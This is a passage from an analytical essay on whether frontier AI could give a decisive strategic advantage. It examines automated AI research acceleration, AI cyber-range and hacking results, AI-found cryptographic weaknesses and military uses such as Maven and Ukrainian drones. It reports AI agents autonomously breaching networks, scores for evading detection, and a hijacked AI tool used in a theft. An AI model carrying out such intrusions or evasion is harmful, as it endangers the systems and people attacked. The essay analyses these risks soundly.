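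General capability indexes show no break like the one in the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR researchers published on 5 December to explain this: models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model that predicts text much better might not score much better after thinking at length. For now, the sevenfold figure is evidence of rapid progress in pretraining, but it does not show that AI research has sped up sevenfold.

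### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, it has two conditions. The company must observe or expect its models' capabilities advancing at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Automated research must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

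In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had sped up its progress, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just under two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the twofold threshold.

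In early November Anthropic warned investors that it might imminently meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had. In its amended stock-market filing, the company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statement is partly a forecast, which the policy allows because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one, but it is not a measurement showing that AI has doubled the pace. It also adds little to METR's assessment, because both draw on Anthropic's internal data. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

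### Speed-up, compounding and the gap to followers

The evidence that AI speeds up AI research at the leading companies is now strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain. OpenAI's task records, Anthropic's tests and METR's review have different weaknesses, but all indicate a speedup. It is plausible that AI has doubled the pace of overall progress at Anthropic, though METR would not be surprised if the factor were nearer 1.3 or nearer 3.

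Compounding has much weaker support. A single doubling of the pace doesn't show that the pace will keep rising, and nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's scores as roughly a straight line both before and after the break. Cotra partly answers this by pointing out that ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new pace. A feedback loop could therefore already exist even though the line is steady. That loop might be too weak to produce any further acceleration, as happens in the simple model when r is close to 1. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year. Compounding is therefore a real possibility, and Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation of it would reach superintelligence within a year.

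Little evidence so far suggests that the speed-up has widened the gap between the leader and its followers, at least among public models. If a follower was three months behind in October 2025, and the leader then doubled its pace while the follower kept to the old one, the follower would have been seven and a half months behind a year later. If the leader had sped up by a factor of only 1.4, METR's lower figure, the lag would still have grown to more than five and a half months. But on Artificial Analysis's indexes, the best Chinese models stayed between 2 and 3.5 months behind from April to November 2026. Either the followers also sped up, by using AI themselves or by copying, or the public frontier did not accelerate as much as Anthropic's internal index did.

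Anthropic's acceleration also looks partly like a follower catching up. In nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI pulled ahead in 2024, and Anthropic overtook it after Anthropic's models began to improve faster. We would expect this sequence if new methods spread from one company to the next. But it isn't evidence about the models companies keep private, and a leader's best AI for research would be among those.

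Compounding would also widen the gap between a leader and a follower that stays a fixed number of months behind. At r = 1.2, the doubling time halves after six doublings, so the same lag in months would then equal twice as many doublings.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. They designed many of the metrics to show whether people can still oversee the work, but several would help test the three claims.

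| Claim | Most useful metrics | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | Trials that compare people, people with AI, and AI alone on research tasks; software that records how researchers spend their time | Teams with AI finish matched tasks much sooner, including tasks that involve choosing what to study |
| The speed-up compounds | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score, alongside researcher headcount and the division of compute between activities | The fall gets steeper year after year without matching growth in staff or in compute for experiments |
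| The speed-up widens the gap | The same fall in compute, measured separately for each company and including unreleased models | The leader's yearly gain exceeds its followers' gains by a growing margin |

Staff surveys would be cheaper than trials, but METR's 2025 result is a good reason not to rely on them. Another proposed metric, the share of research spending that goes to compute, would show whether companies were replacing people with AI but not whether research was getting faster, since the share also rises when chips become more expensive or companies buy more of them.

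The compute needed to reach a fixed score comes closest to measuring r, because analysts could compare efficiency gains with growth in research effort. Chan and colleagues consider this fairly feasible to measure, although companies might have to train extra models to get accurate figures. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the other metrics, including how companies divide their compute. An American system would not cover Chinese laboratories, so comparing the leader with its main rivals would still require estimates from published models. Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence because it could speed up other developers, and the company would have the same reason to keep its efficiency figures from the public.

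## Evidence from hacking and code-breaking

If advanced AI is a superweapon, the evidence will probably appear first in hacking, which needs no factories. Frontier models are already good at hacking, and states already hack one another, so test results can be compared with real conflicts. Hacking is also the quickest route to a decisive advantage in Aschenbrenner's argument. The absence of one-sided cyber victories in 2026 is therefore stronger evidence against him than the absence of AI-built armies, which is weak evidence because armies take years to build.

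### What a decisive cyber advantage would require

To disarm a nuclear-armed rival by hacking, a state would need four things at once:

- many flaws that nobody else knows about, in the systems the rival depends on
- reliable access to defended systems, including military networks that have no connection to the internet and staff who watch for intruders
- damage that lasts longer than the rival needs to restore or replace what it lost
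- a rival that can neither repair the flaws in time nor hit back by other means

Reliability may be the hardest of these, because a nuclear deterrent can work even if most of it fails. If an attacker has to disable 20 independent systems at once, with a 95% chance of success against each, the chance of disabling all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% it rises to 82%, which still leaves almost a one-in-five chance of retaliation. Real systems are not fully independent, and a flaw shared by all of them would improve the attacker's odds, but repairing that flaw could also shut the attacker out of every system.

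OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability covers roughly the first half of this list. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working programs to exploit them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. According to OODA Loop, Astra was the first model OpenAI put in this category. The definition leaves out how long the damage lasts and whether the victim can recover and retaliate, so a Critical model could still fall far short of a decisive advantage.

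### Test results from Mythos to Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that, in the company's own tests, the model scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity* (brontosaurusrex, 2026) quotes Anthropic's security researchers as writing that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

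The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

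The table gives the number of attempts in which each model completed a range. A dash means that AISI has not reported a figure.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | none | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | none |
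| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is the hardest of the three. AISI spent five months building it and, unlike in earlier ranges, did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, after the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

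The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the range had automated security controls but no staff to respond to an intrusion. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can find their own way through a well-built network, but no evidence that they could stay hidden there, keep their access or do lasting damage.

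A separate test suggests that staying hidden is still a weakness. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave the model an average score of 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for evasion was 52%, compared with 51% for the older model, and a surprise attack on a nuclear power's command systems would need evasion. Irregular thought the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI describes Zero Energy as a more secure network, but it had no one on watch, so it was probably easier than the hardest of Irregular's targets.

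### How quickly other developers came close

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and matched its first result on The Last Ones. The later version of Mythos Preview did better, but ten attempts are too few to tell a model that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60%. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that Anthropic was still ahead, since no model had completed that range before.

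AISI has not yet tested other companies' newest models, including Anthropic's successors to Mythos Preview, on Zero Energy. Results from this range therefore do not show whether OpenAI was ahead of its rivals in December or its model was tested first.

Open-weight models were further behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on short tasks the Chinese model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched closed models released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, later repeated part of that jump.

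A lag of that size matters more in hacking than in slower-moving fields. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with a lead of four to seven months can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its follower can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, so the factor may have been larger.

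Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowed the gap again in October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the filtered model kept about five-sixths of the new generation's gain. Much of its hacking ability probably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which no developer would want to remove. Moonshot has since published the weights, so others can try to train the missing ability back in.

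Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81% on one test is not enough to show that it matches the best American models. A decisive advantage would depend on rare abilities such as building the most serious kind of exploit. Kimi K3 never managed this in July's government tests, and the 81% score doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro can.

### Two sets of results in cryptography

A break in widely used encryption could be worth more to a state than any number of software flaws. A programmer can often repair a flaw in one program within days, but if the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, everyone who uses the method has to replace it. In late 2026, AI produced two separate sets of results in this field, and Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people were treating them as one.

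Anthropic published the first set on 30 November. An internal Claude model had found new results about lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Lattices underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. The main result is a faster quantum attack on some of the structured lattices that such standards use.

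A panel of cryptographers assessed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack's running time is quasi-polynomial, roughly n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. With base-2 logarithms and no constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the work from 2^64 to 2^81 steps. If the work grew exponentially, as 2^n, it would rise from 2^256 to 2^512.

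These figures show only the shape of the growth. The constants in the real attack are so large that, by CIRG's estimate, even 2^1000 quantum operations (a number with 302 digits) would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need much less computation, but still far more than is feasible. Stronger versions of the standards add components but keep n at 256, so the new attack's advantage does not grow with them.

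CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether any improvement will make the standards easier to break. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. Other results in Anthropic's papers strengthened the case for some kinds of lattice encryption, so this work helped defenders at least as much as attackers.

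The second set of results is secret and potentially more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

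After the companies told the US government about the discoveries, the National Security Agency (NSA) on 2 December urged the owners of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. A cryptographer quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* called such a warning "quite rare". In the same article, US agencies said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

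Outsiders can only guess which methods are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used to protect internet traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. He is a cryptography engineer and his reading is careful, but he had no access to the findings. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Both views can be right, since a method can become much weaker and still be too hard to break in practice.

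Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, which matters a great deal for the balance of power. They haven't said publicly whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, a state that hoped to keep such a discovery to itself could expect others to make it soon. Even if they didn't, more than one laboratory can look for such weaknesses. Both companies are American, however, so we can't tell from this whether a Chinese laboratory could have done the same.

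### Attacks on real targets

AI has already carried out intrusions outside the laboratory. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists several. The first, which Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, was a large espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR found that about 700 agents took part. By mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country.

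Booz Allen sells cyber services to the American government and concludes that the United States must build "cyber overmatch", so its judgement of the threat deserves some caution. Its examples still show that AI can do most of the work of a real intrusion. None of them disabled a country's defences or forced a government to give way.

The largest theft of the year depended much less on the attackers' AI. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The thieves had prepared for months and had taken control of one of Binance's own AI tools. In the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the takeover of this tool was the only new element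 and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft shows that adopting AI creates new weaknesses, but it's poor evidence that the side with the best model wins, because North Korea has no known frontier model.

Most attackers seem to use AI to do familiar things faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the rise largely to publicly available attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. This is much closer to the spread of a general-purpose tool than to the use of a secret weapon, although a state with a secret weapon would try to keep it out of such statistics.

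### Whether AI favours attack or defence

An attacker who finds a software flaw can exploit it, but if the software's maker finds it first, nobody can exploit it once users have installed the fix. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation.

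Rapid repair makes it hard for an attacker to keep a stock of secret software flaws. Suppose an attacker knows of 100, and defenders with similar tools find and fix 20% of those left each month. After five months 33 remain, and after a year only 7. If defenders fix only 5% a month, 77 remain after five months and 54 after a year. The attacker's advantage therefore depends as much on how thoroughly defenders maintain their systems as on how good the attacker's model is.

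AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic (2026) gave Mythos Preview first to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, whose software runs on a large share of the world's computers. In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refused fewer security requests (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). For Mythos Preview, the head start over open-weight models lasted about five months, which is enough time to repair a popular browser but not to replace old equipment in a power station or hospital.

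David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). His argument is plausible because an attacker loses little when an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, while a defender's agent that shuts down a hospital's records by mistake can do as much harm as an intruder. Horne expects an unprecedented rise in incidents within months, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

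AI could help attackers in general without giving the leading AI country an advantage. If cheap open models let dozens of states and criminal groups do more damage, the leading country may suffer more than its rivals, because more of its economy is online. AI could therefore make hacking much more destructive without being a superweapon.

### What a short exclusive lead is worth

A lead of a few months could be extremely valuable to an intelligence agency, even if it never disarmed anyone. An agency that gets into a rival's networks while it alone has the tools may be able to stay there after the rival fixes the flaws that let it in. It can also copy, in one night, documents that remain useful for years.

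Breaking encryption is worth even more. A software flaw loses most of its value when the victim repairs it, but switching to a new encryption method doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later (advisory quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Suppose an agency has stored five years of a rival's messages and learns to break their encryption six months before the rival switches to a new method. It can then read five and a half years of messages. If it learns to do this a year after the switch, it can still read everything it stored before the switch.

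Such an advantage could affect negotiations, expose spies and reveal military plans, but it would not by itself stop a submarine from launching its missiles. By issuing its warning, the United States also told every other government to change its encryption, and so gave up part of whatever intelligence value the discoveries had.

The public record up to early December 2026 shows that the leading companies had a temporary advantage, far short of a decisive one, which others matched within weeks or months. Models have made great progress towards finding unknown flaws and getting into well-built networks, but no public test or incident shows them doing lasting damage that leaves a defended state unable to recover or retaliate. Rivals caught up and defenders made repairs quickly, which moderately favours the general-purpose technology picture. The Zero Energy results are close to neutral, because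 both pictures are compatible with rapid improvement in hacking. A leading model that reliably beat alert defenders, in ways that no rival could match or repair for a year, would be strong evidence for the superweapon picture. Intelligence agencies would have good reason to hide such a model, so the public record is stronger evidence against a lasting lead by an AI company than against a secret lead held by a state.

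## Evidence from military use

Armed forces use both narrow AI and general frontier models. Narrow AI does one job, such as recognising a tank in a video, steering a drone or tracking an incoming missile. Frontier models summarise intelligence, suggest plans, organise supplies and write software. The software that steers a drone can run on the drone itself, and many countries can build it. Narrow AI could therefore transform warfare without giving much advantage to the country with the best frontier model.

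### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test of narrow AI so far. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, attribute 75 to 85% of frontline casualties to drones. AI helps most when Russian jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, because onboard software can finish the flight once a person has chosen the target. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot said an attack on what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away would have been impossible without this guidance.

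Estimates of how much AI guidance improves a drone's success rate depend on the baseline. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that autonomous navigation raises the rate from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%. An unnamed Ukrainian official quoted in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* put the hit rate of manually controlled drones at 30–50%. With that baseline, the gain would be about twofold instead of fivefold. Neither figure comes from a trial of similar drones against similar targets, so there is much better evidence that AI guidance helps than of how much it helps.

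Drones were a large part of why Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Much of that success had causes other than AI, including mass production, longer range and attacks on Russian radar. Fibre-optic cables also protect drones from jamming without AI.

AI may contribute even less to Ukraine's long-range strikes. In RBC-Ukraine's *More effective than Shaheds* (2026), unnamed sources put the hit rate of Ukraine's long-range drones at 10–12%, compared with 3–5% for Russia's Shaheds. But most of these drones simply follow pre-programmed routes, according to a Russian security source quoted by the state news agency Tass and cited by the defence publisher Janes. The source has an interest in the war, but if the claim is true, the higher hit rate is not evidence that AI makes the strikes more effective.

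The front was still shifting in June, and Horowitz and colleagues thought Ukraine's new capabilities might not make a settlement more likely. So far AI has helped a weaker country defend itself against a nuclear power, but it has not given either side a decisive victory.

### Maven and the campaign against Iran

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System combines narrow and general AI. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built it to put drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that computer-vision models mark possible targets and the system ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike them. People check the results and order the strike. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September.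 Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that the system now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials credited AI with much of the speed, and DefenseScoop quoted the campaign's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, on how much time it saved. The table lists the main claims.

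| Claim | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched the performance of more than 2,000 | The American targeting team in the 2003 Iraq war | An assessment of army exercises in 2023–24, cited by CSIS |
| Computer vision makes targeting ten times as fast, and language models add a fivefold gain | Targeting without these tools | An unnamed official, cited by CSIS |
| Work that took hours or days now takes seconds | Earlier methods, not specified | Cooper, quoted by DefenseScoop |
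| The first day against Iran was a tenfold increase | What was possible before Maven | CSIS, without a calculation |
| The first day was nearly double the scale | The opening of the 2003 Iraq war | Cooper, quoted by Bloomberg |

Only the first claim comes from anything like a test, and it compares an exercise with a war. Frontier models also contributed little to the gain, because Palantir did not announce that it would bring Anthropic's Claude onto classified networks until November 2024. This gain, the largest published, therefore came mainly from narrow AI and from putting the data in one place. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

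The first day's total may also exaggerate how fast Maven works during a war. American forces hit about 13,000 targets in 38 days, averaging about 340 a day, a third of the first day's rate. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance.

Major news organisations agree that the military used Claude in the US campaign in Iran but differ on what it did. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Claude helped assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Washington Post's account, reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), described Claude as central to the campaign. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) instead describes it as an add-on that makes Maven's other parts easier to use and does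 not itself recommend targets. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, says American forces also used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Nobody has published evidence that either operation would have gone worse without Claude.

After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven with other companies' models within months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael was defending his own department's decision, and he gave no measurements. Still, if Claude had provided a decisive advantage, giving it up would have been a serious loss. Because the replacements were also American, the switch does not show whether a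 Chinese model would have done as well.

Officials have said much less about accuracy than about speed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war and killed more than 170 people. According to Defense One, the building had been part of a neighbouring military base until about ten years earlier, and American intelligence had missed the change. Defense One concludes that the military was choosing targets faster than people could check them. The outdated record could have caused the same mistake in a slower campaign, but analysts would have had more time to notice the error.

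The campaign was very one-sided. *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026) reports more than 13,500 strikes and the loss of 13 American service members. Cooper said the strikes had damaged or destroyed more than 85% of the industry that made Iran's missiles, drones and warships. He did not attribute these results to AI. The Gulf War of 1991, Aschenbrenner's main example, was just as one-sided and involved no frontier models, so the outcome in Iran is weak evidence that AI now decides wars.

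### Whether AI threatens nuclear retaliation

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets a strict test for a decisive military advantage from advanced AI. The technology would have to improve military capability very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere before it was complete. It would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation, which depends on submarines, mobile missiles, their command systems and the weakness of the other side's missile defences.

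An attacker would have to find and destroy every nuclear-armed submarine at sea at nearly the same time. No government has publicly demonstrated this ability, and the recent wars provide no evidence about it because neither Iran nor Ukraine has such submarines. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon relays a suggestion that, if AI made the oceans transparent, nuclear powers could keep their submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

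There is more evidence about mobile missiles, because American and Israeli forces spent weeks hunting Iran's. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that American intelligence judged about half of Iran's launchers to be intact after five weeks. Israel counted only 20–25% as operational because it left out launchers trapped underground. Iran had hidden many launchers in tunnels and kept others moving.

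*U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), New York Times reporting published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, states that by early May Iran had about 70% of its mobile launchers and had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. The White House disputed these figures, and Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that Cooper rejected them before Congress.

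The public figures are hard to reconcile. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put Iran's pre-war stock at roughly 2,500 ballistic missiles. If Iran kept 70% of them, it had fired or lost only about 750, yet Cooper reported more than 1,500 interceptions. Either one of these figures is badly wrong or Iran had many more missiles than outsiders thought.

Israel's count is more useful for judging a disarming strike, since a buried launcher cannot fire until someone digs it out. Even by that count, at least a fifth of Iran's launchers still worked after five weeks. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 100 of a rival's launchers, an attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one, assuming the outcomes are independent, and would have to finish before the rival could fire.

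Iran is an imperfect comparison. American commanders were saving scarce bunker-busting bombs for possible wars in Asia, and a nuclear attacker could use far more powerful weapons against tunnels. It is also unclear how much AI helped in the search for launchers. But the search was difficult even for a force that dominated the air over a country with few working air defences.

Attacks on command systems would have to stop every valid launch order. Cooper reported more than 2,000 strikes on Iran's command structure and said they caused paralysis and confusion. The attacks also killed the Supreme Leader, but Iran kept launching missiles and drones. An attacker could also try hacking, but Fearon expects nuclear powers to isolate their command networks more strictly and to combine encryption with random codes printed on paper. No mathematical discovery can break a code that is truly random, kept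 secret and used only once. Fearon also points out that disabling communications is temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

Missile defence improved in the Iran war, mostly for reasons other than AI. Cooper credited a network that linked American and partner forces. His count of interceptions does not give a success rate without the number of missiles that got through. The United States used more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors, which would take over two years to produce at the 2025 rate. Better software could reduce waste, but it could not replace the interceptors. Stopping a nuclear attack is also much harder, because a single missed warhead can destroy a city.

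A nuclear power could also get around a good missile shield. Fearon mentions decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably and smuggled bombs, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Russia's concern about American missile defence seems to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a warhead across an ocean.

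Fearon's argument is weaker if AI progress is very fast. Nuclear powers need time to move submarines, build decoys and isolate networks, and a rival might gain a dangerous ability before they finish. He replies that no leader could be confident in a disarming strike that depended on thousands of untested steps. That is a good reason to expect restraint, but a desperate leader might attempt a strike without that confidence.

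No public evidence through 2026 shows AI passing the strict test. This counts against the prediction that current models would already be decisive. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because supporters of both views could expect nuclear deterrence to survive the AI of 2026.

### Why armies adopt general technologies slowly

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argued in *Engines of Power* (2023) that scholars of military innovation had paid too much attention to specific inventions, such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. General-purpose technologies change armies in many ways at once, but only after long delays, because people must learn new skills and organisations must change how they work. Some of the benefit comes indirectly, through a more productive civilian economy, so countries with strong civilian industries in the technology gain the most. The paper's main historical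 case is electricity.

Katzke and Futerman cite this work when they argue that rivals could keep rough military parity if AI spreads gradually. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) summarises a later version of Ding's argument, in which a sprint to develop advanced AI leads into a marathon of adoption. Jackson treats military adoption as a separate race from the development of AGI, so on this view a country could build the best model and still have the weaker army.

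Maven's history largely fits this argument. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 but only ordered its leaders to make it a permanent, budgeted programme in March 2026. In 2025, government auditors found that the wider effort to connect American forces still lacked a guiding framework and concrete goals. Secure computing is another bottleneck, because the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data.

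Even officials with access to frontier models cannot always use them well. One told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents or connect AI to email. This is one person's estimate, and most of the difference comes from the systems around the model.

The United States has been slow to buy cheap drones too. By June 2026 the Pentagon had ordered 22,320 through a new programme and received fewer than 3,000. Ukraine produced about four million robotic and autonomous systems in 2025, or roughly the number in the entire American order every two days.

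But Ukraine is also evidence that militaries can adopt AI quickly. Soldiers, start-ups and government agencies there can take a product from prototype to the front within weeks. Maven's user base doubled in about eight months once the United States was at war. These examples support Ding and Dafoe's emphasis on skills and organisation, but they show that a frightened government can speed up adoption.

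### Whether AI could design the weapons itself

AI might also shorten the delay by designing weapons and planning their production, as supporters of the superweapon view expect. *Against racing to AGI* argues that even this might not lead to complete domination.

The evidence that current models can do such design work is strongest for software. The records of OpenAI and Anthropic show that AI already writes large amounts of code and can carry out well-defined research. Military software could improve in the same way, although CSIS notes that neither the Pentagon nor its contractors have publicly confirmed using AI to write Maven's code. The evidence is much weaker for physical weapons. Nobody has publicly identified a weapon in service that an AI system designed by itself, and a model's skill at coding does not show that it can produce a reliable missile or submarine sensor.

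Design also takes up only part of the time needed to field a weapon. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to reach the troops, with three years spent on design and seven on testing, building factories and training. If AI cut the design time to three months, the weapon would still take more than seven years. The manufacturer of Patriot interceptors already has a working design and wants to increase production from about 650 a year to 2,000, but officials say the supply of rocket motors cannot grow as quickly as the government wants.

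Fearon therefore thinks the most important military effect of AGI may be on the defence industry. A country that used AGI to make its factories radically more productive could gain a huge advantage over others, but this would depend on political and organisational choices as well as on the AI model. Robots that built and ran the factories would remove some of this dependence.

AI-designed weapons will probably appear first among cheap drones and software, which armies can test and replace within weeks. Rivals can also study and copy these quickly. Tracking every submarine or stopping every missile would require large networks of sensors and interceptors, so AI design may take longest to help with these abilities, which the strict test requires.

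### What secrecy hides and what would count as evidence

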